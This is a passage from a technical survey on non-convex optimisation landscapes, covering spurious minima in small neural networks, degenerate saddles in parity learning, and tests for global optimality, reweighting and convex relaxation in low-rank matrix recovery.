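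If g is small enough, this is positive at some small distance r in every direction. The loss everywhere on the sphere of radius r is then higher than at its centre, so there is a local minimum inside the sphere. When g is very small, r can be about 2g/λ. Safran and Shamir checked these inequalities by computer with guaranteed precision, and in every case the minimum lay within 0.000002 of the point where the run had stopped. They also bounded how much the loss can change over that distance, which showed that the minimum is not global.

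The result does not depend on the exact target. If the inputs have more than k dimensions, padding the weight vectors with zeros preserves the minimum. If the vᵢ are random Gaussian vectors in high dimension, they are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so the bad minima still exist with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the dimension grows.

Ordinary gradient descent runs also get stuck at these minima. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent with η = 0.1 from 1,000 random starts for each pair of target width and trained width up to 20. When the two widths were equal and below 6, every run seemed to reach a global minimum. When they were equal and at least 6, some runs ended at a spurious minimum, and the share that did rose with the width, apparently towards 1. The usual strict-saddle guarantee does not rule out these failures, because the runs end at points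 where the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues.

#### What extra width repairs

As in low-rank recovery, extra capacity helps. Far fewer runs ended at a spurious minimum when the network had one more neuron than the target, although Safran and Shamir prove that such minima still exist for target widths of 8 and of 10 to 19. With two or more extra neurons, no run ended at a spurious minimum. Some may still exist, because 1,000 runs could easily miss a minimum that catches fewer than about 0.3% of them. Safran and Shamir conjecture that enough extra neurons remove all spurious minima.

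Theorems for general non-linear networks usually give a weaker guarantee, that from every point some path leads to a lower loss without ever going up. Such a path can begin with a long flat stretch, so gradient descent may still get stuck at a local minimum. These theorems also require extremely wide networks. With a finite, arbitrary data set and no spare width, the loss of even a single neuron can have many spurious minima.

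### A final layer with a benign landscape

Simplifying everything before the last layer gives a cleaner result. A classification network turns each training example into a vector of features, and the last layer computes one score per class from them. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) treats the feature vectors as free unknowns, as if the earlier layers could produce any features. It then minimises the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, plus a penalty on the squared size of the unknowns.

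They prove that every critical point of this loss is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, so the landscape is fully benign. At the global minima, all examples of a class have the same feature vector, and the vectors of different classes are as far apart as possible. The angle between any two class vectors is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. Image classifiers develop almost the same pattern, called neural collapse, late in training.

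The scores are products of the last layer's weights and the features, so the problem resembles low-rank matrix recovery, and Zhu and colleagues adapted their proof from that field. Using this result, they also fixed the last layer at its known optimal arrangement and reduced the number of features to the number of classes. This cut the memory needed to train an 18-layer image network by more than 20% with no loss of accuracy on new images.

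The model leaves out the layers that produce the features, so it lacks the depth that creates degenerate saddles. It explains why the last layer is easy to train once the rest of the network is flexible enough, but not why the rest is easy to train.

### Hard to train without bad minima

Deep linear networks contain no target that is hard to learn, so studying them cannot settle whether a landscape without bad minima makes training easy. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, a class of models that does contain such targets. In a deep linear network, each layer passes its output to a single next layer. In a tree tensor network, a node can receive several vectors from different branches, and its output is linear in each of them when the others are fixed. The simplest example is the product xy, which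 is linear in x and in y separately but not in both together.

We can encode the bit 0 as (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1). A node with two inputs and one output then needs a table of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers, and with the right numbers it can act as any two-input logic gate, such as AND, OR or XOR (which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1). A tree of XOR gates computes the parity of d bits, that is, whether the number of ones is odd. For d = 64, the tree has 63 nodes and 504 trainable numbers, and is quick to evaluate.

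#### Why gradient descent cannot learn parities

Suppose the target is the parity of some unknown subset of the d bits. In 1998 Kearns proved that no method can learn all such targets in polynomial time if it uses the data only through averages of limited precision. Gradient descent is such a method, since the gradient of the loss is an average over the data.

The reason is that the gradient hardly depends on the target. With labels y of 1 and −1 and squared error, the target affects the derivative with respect to a weight w only through the average of y · ∂T/∂w, where T is the network's output. The 2ᵈ possible targets, one parity for each subset, are uncorrelated with each other over random inputs, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of their 2ᵈ averages add up to at most the average of (∂T/∂w)². If that is 1, a typical average has size at most 2^(−d/2), which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for d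 = 64.

This is a weakness of the method, because somewhat more than d random examples usually determine the subset, and a computer can find it quickly by solving linear equations modulo 2. The theorem also concerns the worst case. Gradient descent fails on some parities, but most targets may be easy.

#### Every minimum-norm local minimum is global

Furman and colleagues prove that every minimum-norm local minimum has zero loss, for every target the network can represent, parities included. A point is minimum-norm if no other weights that compute the same function have a smaller sum of squares. For two weights with a given product, these are the points with |w₁| = |w₂|. Bad local minima at minimum-norm points therefore cannot be why some targets are hard to learn. Furman and colleagues also verified the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

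The proof generalises the example with three weights. At a minimum-norm critical point with positive loss, some connections between nodes must have unused directions, along which the nodes at both ends are zero. Take a connected group of N nodes joined by such connections, and change each of them by an amount t along the unused directions. If only some of the nodes change, nothing happens, because a signal that one node sends along an unused direction reaches a neighbour that ignores it. If all N change together, the output changes by exactly tᴺU, where U is a pattern that one can choose to point against the current error R. The loss then changes by

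tᴺ⟨R, U⟩ + ½t²ᴺ‖U‖²,

up to a constant factor. Since ⟨R, U⟩ is negative, the loss falls for small t, and the point is not a local minimum. With three weights at the origin, N is 3 and the formula gives −t³ + ½t⁶.

Furman and colleagues call this landscape benign in a weaker sense than the opening section's definition, which also requires strict saddles. The descent above is of order tᴺ, so it provides no negative curvature when N is 3 or more.

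#### The saddle in the parity problem

For the parity of all d bits, where d is a power of two and at least 4, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every entry of every node is ½. There the network gives "odd" and "even" equal weight for every input, and the loss is ⅛. The gradient is zero, and the point has minimum norm because the nodes at the two ends of each connection use it equally.

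The error at this point is the parity pattern itself, whose sign flips whenever one input bit flips. A node at the edge of the tree that still has its original entries adds up its inputs with equal weights, so the alternating signs cancel. To reduce the error, a change must therefore involve all d/2 nodes that read input bits, and the root as well. Within a small distance s of the saddle, the loss can thus fall by at most

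C · s^(d/2 + 1),

where C does not depend on s. For d = 64 the exponent is 33, while a strict saddle has exponent 2. Furman and colleagues call this a saddle of order at least d/2, and conjecture from numerical checks at d = 4 and 8 that the true order is d − 2.

If the loss falls like sᵏ with distance s from the saddle, where k > 2, then s grows at a rate proportional to sᵏ⁻¹, and escape from a starting distance s₀ takes time of order s₀^(−(k−2)). With k = 33 and s₀ = 0.1, this is about 10³¹ units of time, ignoring constants, whereas escaping a strict saddle takes a few units.

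#### What this does to the inference

The argument that a network with no bad minima is easy to train assumed that its saddles are strict. The parity saddle is a second-order stationary point, yet its loss is far from zero. Perturbed gradient descent is guaranteed only to reach a point of this kind, so it could stop at the parity saddle and still satisfy its guarantee. Using higher derivatives to find a descent direction does not solve the problem in general either. Furman and colleagues cite a proof that finding a local minimum to fourth order can be NP-hard.

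Kearns's theorem also limits what anyone can prove about such models. Suppose that for every parity the loss had no bad minima, its saddles were strict with constants shrinking only polynomially in d, and its derivatives were polynomially bounded. Perturbed gradient descent would then learn every parity in a polynomial number of steps, which the theorem rules out. Any model that can express parities must therefore violate at least one of these conditions for some targets. The saddle of Furman and colleagues is a natural candidate for the violation, but they do not prove that runs from typical starts come near it, or that it explains why parities are hard to learn.

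Conversely, trouble in training does not prove that there is a bad minimum. In deep linear networks, the order of the saddle at the origin depends on the number of layers. In the parity problem, the order depends on how many parts of the solution must appear together before any of them helps. The same effect appears in the linear correlation Γ, which is zero because the parity of two or more bits is uncorrelated with each individual bit. The escape times of Rawal and DeWeese therefore do not apply.

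#### The assumptions

The theorem on local minima assumes four things beyond unlimited data, and Furman and colleagues give or cite a counterexample for each.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The point has minimum norm | a network with three branches has a spurious minimum at loss ½ |
| The network can represent the target exactly | the best rank-one approximation of an array with three or more indices can have spurious minima |
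| The loss is the squared error | even a two-layer linear network with a narrow middle can have spurious minima |
| The connections form a tree | networks with a ring of connections can have spurious minima |

The condition on the norm matters most for training. In the counterexample, the target has three components and the network has learned two of them. To add the third, three small vectors must grow together, so the reduction in the loss is of third order in their size. But the middle node also contains entries that have no effect on the output while the vectors are zero. Once the vectors grow, these entries produce errors that raise the loss by a second-order amount, which outweighs the reduction. A minimum-norm point has no such entries.

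If the weights start at minimum norm, gradient flow keeps them there, by the same conservation law that fixes the differences between squared weights in the three-weight example. A random start almost never has exactly minimum norm, though a small random start comes close. Penalising the squared size of the weights makes the imbalance decay exponentially, but training then minimises the penalised loss, which the theorem does not cover. Without the minimum-norm condition, Furman and colleagues prove only that every non-optimal point has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises.

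They expect their conclusions to hold roughly for stochastic gradient descent as well. The time random noise takes to move a run out of a bad valley grows exponentially with the height of the valley's rim, and a landscape without bad valleys avoids this delay. Noise also moves a run off a degenerate saddle, but the gradient there is too weak to help much, and how long the escape takes is an open problem.

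## Checking whether a run has reached the global minimum

Most real data don't meet the assumptions of any landscape theorem, so a user rarely knows in advance that a run will succeed. In low-rank recovery, the user can still test the result afterwards. When gradient descent on a loss f(X) stops at some X, there are three separate things to check: whether X is a local minimum, whether it is a global minimum, and whether XXᵀ equals the true matrix M*.

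The last two differ because a global minimum can be the wrong answer. Suppose the true matrix is the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, only its diagonal is observed, and the model is xxᵀ. Both x = (1, 1) and x = (1, −1) fit the data exactly, so both are global minima, but the second gives −1 for the missing entries. Too few measurements always leave this kind of ambiguity. A d₁ × d₂ matrix of rank r has r(d₁ + d₂ − r) free parameters, and *Robust Matrix Sensing in the Semi-Random Model* (Gao and Cheng, 2023) gives this as the minimum number of measurements for recovery in general. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10 therefore needs at least 19,900 measurements in general.

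### The size of the loss

The squared-error loss is never negative, so a loss of zero proves that X is a global minimum. If the data are exact and X has enough columns, a run that stalls at a positive loss has not reached a global minimum, because M* has zero loss.

With noisy measurements, the minimum loss is no longer known exactly, but the noise level gives a rough target. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and m = 10,000, the mean squared residual at M* is 0.01, give or take about 0.00014. A global minimum fits at least as well as M*, so a run that stalls at 0.011 has either missed it or has too few columns to represent M*. A residual below 0.01 doesn't prove that the run reached a global minimum, since a bad local minimum of a flexible model can also fit that well.

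### The smallest curvature

To tell a strict saddle from a minimum, the user looks for a negative eigenvalue of the Hessian H, which does not require computing the whole matrix. The product of H with a vector v is approximately

(∇f(x + hv) − ∇f(x − hv)) / 2h

for a small h, which costs two gradients. The Lanczos method starts from a random v, computes Hv, H²v and so on, and finds the smallest curvature along any direction that combines these vectors. The number of products it needs grows like √(L/γ) · log n, where −γ is the eigenvalue to detect and L bounds the curvature. For L/γ = 10,000 the square root is 100.

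The estimate is never below the true smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A clearly negative estimate therefore proves that X is not a minimum, while a non-negative one is only strong evidence that there is no downward curvature. The test also needs a tolerance around zero, because rounding errors can make zero eigenvalues appear slightly negative. When X has r independent columns, rotating them leaves the loss unchanged, so the Hessian at a perfect solution has at least r(r − 1)/2 zero eigenvalues.

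Degenerate saddles pass this test, including the parity saddle of the previous section. So do spurious minima, which need a different test.

### A proof of global optimality

Recall S, the gradient at XXᵀ of a convex loss φ. X is a global minimum of f(X) = φ(XXᵀ) if

- SX = 0, which is the same as a zero gradient of f;
- S has no negative eigenvalue.

The proof takes one line. For any matrix Z without negative eigenvalues, convexity gives

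φ(Z) ≥ φ(XXᵀ) + ⟨S, Z⟩ − ⟨S, XXᵀ⟩.

The last term is zero because SX = 0, and ⟨S, Z⟩ is at least zero because neither S nor Z has a negative eigenvalue. So no Z of any rank has a lower loss. The argument doesn't require exact data or a benign landscape.

For a worked example, take M* to be the 2 × 2 matrix of ones again. This time the user sees all the entries, but the loss gives the diagonal nine times the weight of the rest:

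f(x) = (9/2)(x₁² − 1)² + (9/2)(x₂² − 1)² + (x₁x₂ − 1)².

This is a small version of an example in *Non-Convex Matrix Completion Against a Semi-Random Adversary* (Cheng and Ge, 2018). Suppose a run stops at x = (√0.8, −√0.8) ≈ (0.89, −0.89). The gradient there is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 21.6 and 32, so x is a local minimum. But the diagonal entries of S are 9 × (0.8 − 1) = −1.8 and the off-diagonal entries are −0.8 − 1 = −1.8, so S has eigenvalue −3.6 along (1, 1) and the second condition fails. The table compares this point with two others, for which all the weights are 1.

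| Data matrix | Point x | Loss | Smallest Hessian eigenvalue | Eigenvalues of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all ones, diagonal weight 9 | (√0.8, −√0.8) | 3.6 | 21.6 | −3.6 and 0 |
| diag(3, −0.2) | (√3, 0) | 0.02 | 6.4 | 0 and 0.2 |
| diag(3, 1) | (√3, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | −1 and 0 |

All three points pass the curvature test. The second is a noisy copy of diag(3, 0), and S proves that x is a global minimum although the loss is not zero. In the last row, the earlier diag(3, 1) example, the test on S fails because a second column would fit better. A negative eigenvalue of S shows that the search rank is too low or that the run is stuck, and adding a column deals with either problem. In the first row, adding a column t(1, 1)/√2 changes the loss to 3.6 − 3.6t² + 2.5t⁴, which at first falls as t moves away from zero.

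S can be too large to store, but multiplying it by a vector takes about as much computation as evaluating a gradient, so the Lanczos method works here too. In matrix completion, S is zero except at the observed entries, where it holds the scaled residuals. For two factors U and V with a penalty (λ/2)(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), the second condition is that no singular value of the gradient of φ exceeds λ.

#### Using a spare column

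If X already has more columns than it needs, the curvature test on X is enough. Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang (2022), in *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization with Global Optimality Certification*, bound the distance from the global minimum value f* by

f(X) − f* ≤ ½‖X‖ε₁ + ½‖X̂‖²ε₂ + 2B‖X̂‖²ε₃.

Here ε₁ is the norm of the gradient, −ε₂ is a lower bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues, and ε₃ is the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX, which is close to zero when a column of X is nearly redundant. X̂ is a global minimum, whose norm the user has to bound, and B is the largest curvature of φ at XXᵀ. If ‖X‖, ‖X̂‖ and B are all 1 and each ε is 10⁻⁶, the loss is within 3 × 10⁻⁶ of its minimum. A run stuck at a spurious point fails this check because no column of X is nearly redundant there, so ε₃ is well above zero.

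The bound makes no assumption about the landscape, so a user can certify a successful run even after many failed ones. Zhang and colleagues developed their preconditioned method partly because the spare column shrinks slowly under plain gradient descent.

The Riemannian staircase runs with r columns and adds the spare column, filled with zeros, only when that run ends. It then checks whether S has a negative eigenvalue. If so, it moves the new column along the corresponding eigenvector and continues with r + 1 columns. *Implementing Robust M-Estimators with Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* (2026) uses this procedure for robust estimation. Zhang points out in his 2026 paper on matrix LASSO that, in the worst case, the rank keeps rising until the factor is as large as the full matrix.

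If the problem has constraints, S contains an unknown multiplier for each one, and these must be found before S can be checked. *ASM-6D* (2026), which estimates the pose and shape of objects, has seven constraints. It finds the multipliers by least squares and accepts the solution if S times the solution is zero and the smallest eigenvalue of S is above a small negative tolerance. *Following a Unique Path* (2026) finds the multipliers by moving the candidate solution slightly into the interior of the set of allowed matrices and following a path back.

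### Held-out measurements

To check whether XXᵀ is the true matrix, the user can set some measurements aside before the run. If the entries of the Aᵢ are independent standard Gaussians, the average squared error on the held-out measurements estimates

‖XXᵀ − M*‖² + σ²,

where σ is the noise level. With 200 held-out measurements, the estimate is typically within about 10%. This check catches the wrong zero-loss solutions that appear when X has too many columns. If the user also chooses the stopping time or the best of several runs by the held-out error, the final estimate needs fresh measurements, because the chosen run will look better than it is.

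The check is reliable only if the held-out measurements cover the part of M* that matters. In the diagonal-only example, every held-out entry is also on the diagonal, so (1, −1) passes.

### Restarts

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then keeping the run with the lowest loss out of k fails with probability pᵏ. In the weighted 2 × 2 example, the points that separate good runs from bad ones on the circle of radius 1 are saddles with x₁x₂ = −1/8. Gradient descent with very small steps from a uniformly random start on that circle therefore ends at a bad minimum about 42% of the time. The probability that ten independent runs all fail is about 1 in 6,000.

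The formula can mislead when p comes from the data rather than the random start. Suppose simulations with one run per problem fail 10% of the time. If the starts cause the failures, three runs reduce the failure rate to 0.1%. If instead one problem in ten has too few measurements to solve, the rate stays at 10% however many runs the user makes. The formula can also mislead when the random starts are very small, because they all first turn towards the same leading eigenvectors and so are less independent than they look.

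If the global minimum attracts only one start in 1,000, then 100 random restarts all miss it about 90% of the time, and they may all reach the same wrong loss. When 100 independent runs reach the same loss, up to about 3% of starts could still lead elsewhere, at 95% confidence. Restarts are therefore most useful together with a test, such as the one on S, that can show when a run has reached the global minimum.

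### Assumptions that real data break

| Assumption in the theorems | What happens with real data | What the user can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or nearly isotropic measurements | sampling is uneven, and some directions get far more measurements than others | S, which does not depend on how the data arose |
| Smooth loss | absolute-value losses have kinks, which can create minima that more data do not remove | held-out error and restarts; the Hessian test fails at kinks |
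| Correct rank | singular values often trail off gradually, roughly like 1/i, with no clear cut-off | S after adding a column of zeros |
| Good conditioning | the largest singular value of M* can be up to 10⁸ times the smallest non-zero one | the smallest eigenvalue of S, with a tolerance below the smallest component that matters |

The last row concerns M*. Zhang and colleagues note that more samples improve the conditioning of the loss but not that of M*. Long plateaus therefore remain before the small components appear.

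Zhang (2022) also points out that with noisy data, the global minimum itself may overfit badly. The loss then needs a penalty that puts its global minimum close to M*. The test on S still works if the penalised loss is a convex function of XXᵀ, but it only shows that the run has reached the global minimum of that loss, so the user still needs held-out data to check for overfitting.

### Correct data that create bad minima

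Extra data can break the first assumption even when every value is correct. Cheng and Ge study matrix completion under a semi-random model, in which the user sees each entry with probability at least p, and some entries with a higher probability. This is like sampling entries uniformly at random and then letting an adversary reveal more correct ones.

Suppose M* is all ones and its rows and columns are each split into two equal groups. The user sees 90% of the entries within groups and 10% of those between groups. Up to scale, the average loss then has the weights 9 and 1 from the worked example. For large n, the empirical loss has a local minimum near the vector with entries 0.89 in one group and −0.89 in the other. If the user saw only 10% of the entries both within and between groups, all local minima would be global.

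Let w be the weight within groups. At the bad point, the entries of x are ±√((w − 1)/(w + 1)), and in the 2 × 2 version the curvature along (1, 1) is

4w(w − 3)/(w + 1).

The point is therefore a local minimum when w is above 3, the same factor that appears in the sharp theorems on matrix sensing. As w grows, the point approaches (1, −1), the wrong solution that fits the diagonal exactly. The entries between groups raise the loss at (1, −1), but there are too few of them to remove the nearby local minimum.

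Here, the error on held-out entries is lower than the error over the whole matrix. At the bad point with w = 9, the squared error is 0.04 within groups and 3.24 between them. It averages 0.36 over a random sample of the observed entries but 1.64 over the whole matrix. Weighting each held-out entry by the inverse of its probability of being observed would correct the estimate, but users rarely know these probabilities.

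#### Reweighting the entries

Deleting the surplus entries would restore the benign landscape, but the user doesn't know which they are. Counting the entries per row and column does not help, since all rows and columns in the example have about the same number. Cheng and Ge instead treat the data as a graph with a vertex for each row and column and an edge for each observed entry. They look for non-negative edge weights that make

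Σ (weight of edge ij) · (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

nearly proportional, for every vector z, to the same sum over all possible edges. Taking z = 1 for one group and −1 for the other shows the problem in the example. Only 10% of the observed edges link the two groups, against 50% in the complete graph.

Suitable weights exist, because weight 1 on the uniformly sampled entries and 0 on the rest would work. Cheng and Ge find such weights in time nearly proportional to the number of entries. They prove that every local minimum of the reweighted loss, with the usual penalties, then satisfies ‖UVᵀ − M*‖² ≤ ε‖M*‖². The guarantee requires a large p, which grows like μ⁶r⁶κ⁶/ε², where μ and κ are defined as in the section on matrix sensing.

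*Semi-Random Matrix Completion via Flow-Based Adaptive Reweighting* (Kelner, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes new weights at every step. These weights only have to be good enough to halve the current error, so the running time grows with log(1/ε) instead of a power of 1/ε, and does not depend on κ. The method also tolerates noise, but its running time grows with a high power of r, and the paper is purely theoretical. *Semi-Random Noisy and One-Bit Matrix Completion via Nonconvex Optimization* (Gao, Chen and Cheng, 2026) extends the original reweighting to noisy entries and to entries that reveal only one bit.

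Matrix sensing has the same weakness, but a user cannot simply search for weights that restore restricted isometry, because even checking that property is NP-hard. So Gao and Cheng also reweight at every step, using a condition on the current estimate that a computer can check efficiently. *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (2024) addresses the harder case in which some data are arbitrary outliers.

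### Spectral starts and convex relaxation

If the checks fail, the user can choose a better start or solve a convex problem instead. A spectral start uses the leading eigenvectors of G = (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢAᵢ, which take a modest number of multiplications by G to compute. For phase retrieval with a solution of length 1, G is on average 2x*x*ᵀ + I, whose largest eigenvalue is 3. The start is therefore the leading unit eigenvector of G multiplied by √(λ/3), where λ is its eigenvalue.

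This method needs m of order n log n, again because of the largest measurements. Chi and colleagues describe how dropping measurements above a fixed multiple of the average reduces m to order n. For large n, the best weights are 1 − 1/yᵢ instead of yᵢ, with yᵢ in units of the average. These weights stay below 1, so a large measurement can't dominate. A measurement of 4 has weight 0.75, and one of 0.1 has weight −9. For matrix sensing, a spectral start needs order nr² measurements to be close enough for fast convergence.

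Uneven sampling can also produce a bad spectral start. In another example by Cheng and Ge, there are four groups, and M* has rank 2 with eigenvectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The user sees an entry twice as often if its row and column groups are both odd-numbered or both even-numbered. In the resulting matrix, the false pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 8, while the true pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) has eigenvalue 6. The start therefore includes the false pattern, which is perpendicular to both eigenvectors of M*.

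Convex relaxation drops the factorisation and minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, over all matrices that fit the data. It has no bad minima and needs no special starting point. Additional correct entries cannot make the result worse, because they only add constraints that M* already satisfies.

| Method | Unknowns for n = 10,000 and r = 10 | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
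| Gradient descent from a random start | 100,000 | each step reads the data once | bad minima when the sampling is uneven |
| Gradient descent from a spectral start | 100,000 | as above, plus the eigenvectors | a wrong subspace when the sampling is uneven |
| Convex relaxation | about 50 million | at least of order n³·⁵, or 10¹⁴ | time and memory |

The running time for convex relaxation comes from Kelner and colleagues, who give it for matrix completion with the best current solvers. For matrix sensing, Gao and Cheng give m · n²·⁵, up to logarithmic factors. Kelner and colleagues also cite reports that the fast iterative methods are unreliable on real data, where the pattern of observed entries is usually far from uniform.

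Convex relaxation can also prove that its solution is unique. Let the candidate have singular vectors U and V. Suppose some weighted sum of the measurement matrices equals UVᵀ on the candidate's tangent space, and the rest of the sum has all its singular values below 1. If the measurements also map no non-zero matrix in the tangent space to zero, then every other matrix that fits the data has a larger nuclear norm. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains how an approximate version of this sum is enough, and proofs of exact recovery usually use one. M* could still be a different matrix with a larger nuclear norm, and only further measurements would show that.

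A convex solver can handle small problems directly. In ASM-6D, for example, the matrix in the relaxation is only 10 × 10, and the solution comes from its leading eigenvector. For large problems, the usual compromise is to run a local method on the factors and then test S, which gives the same proof of optimality as the convex solver without storing the full matrix.
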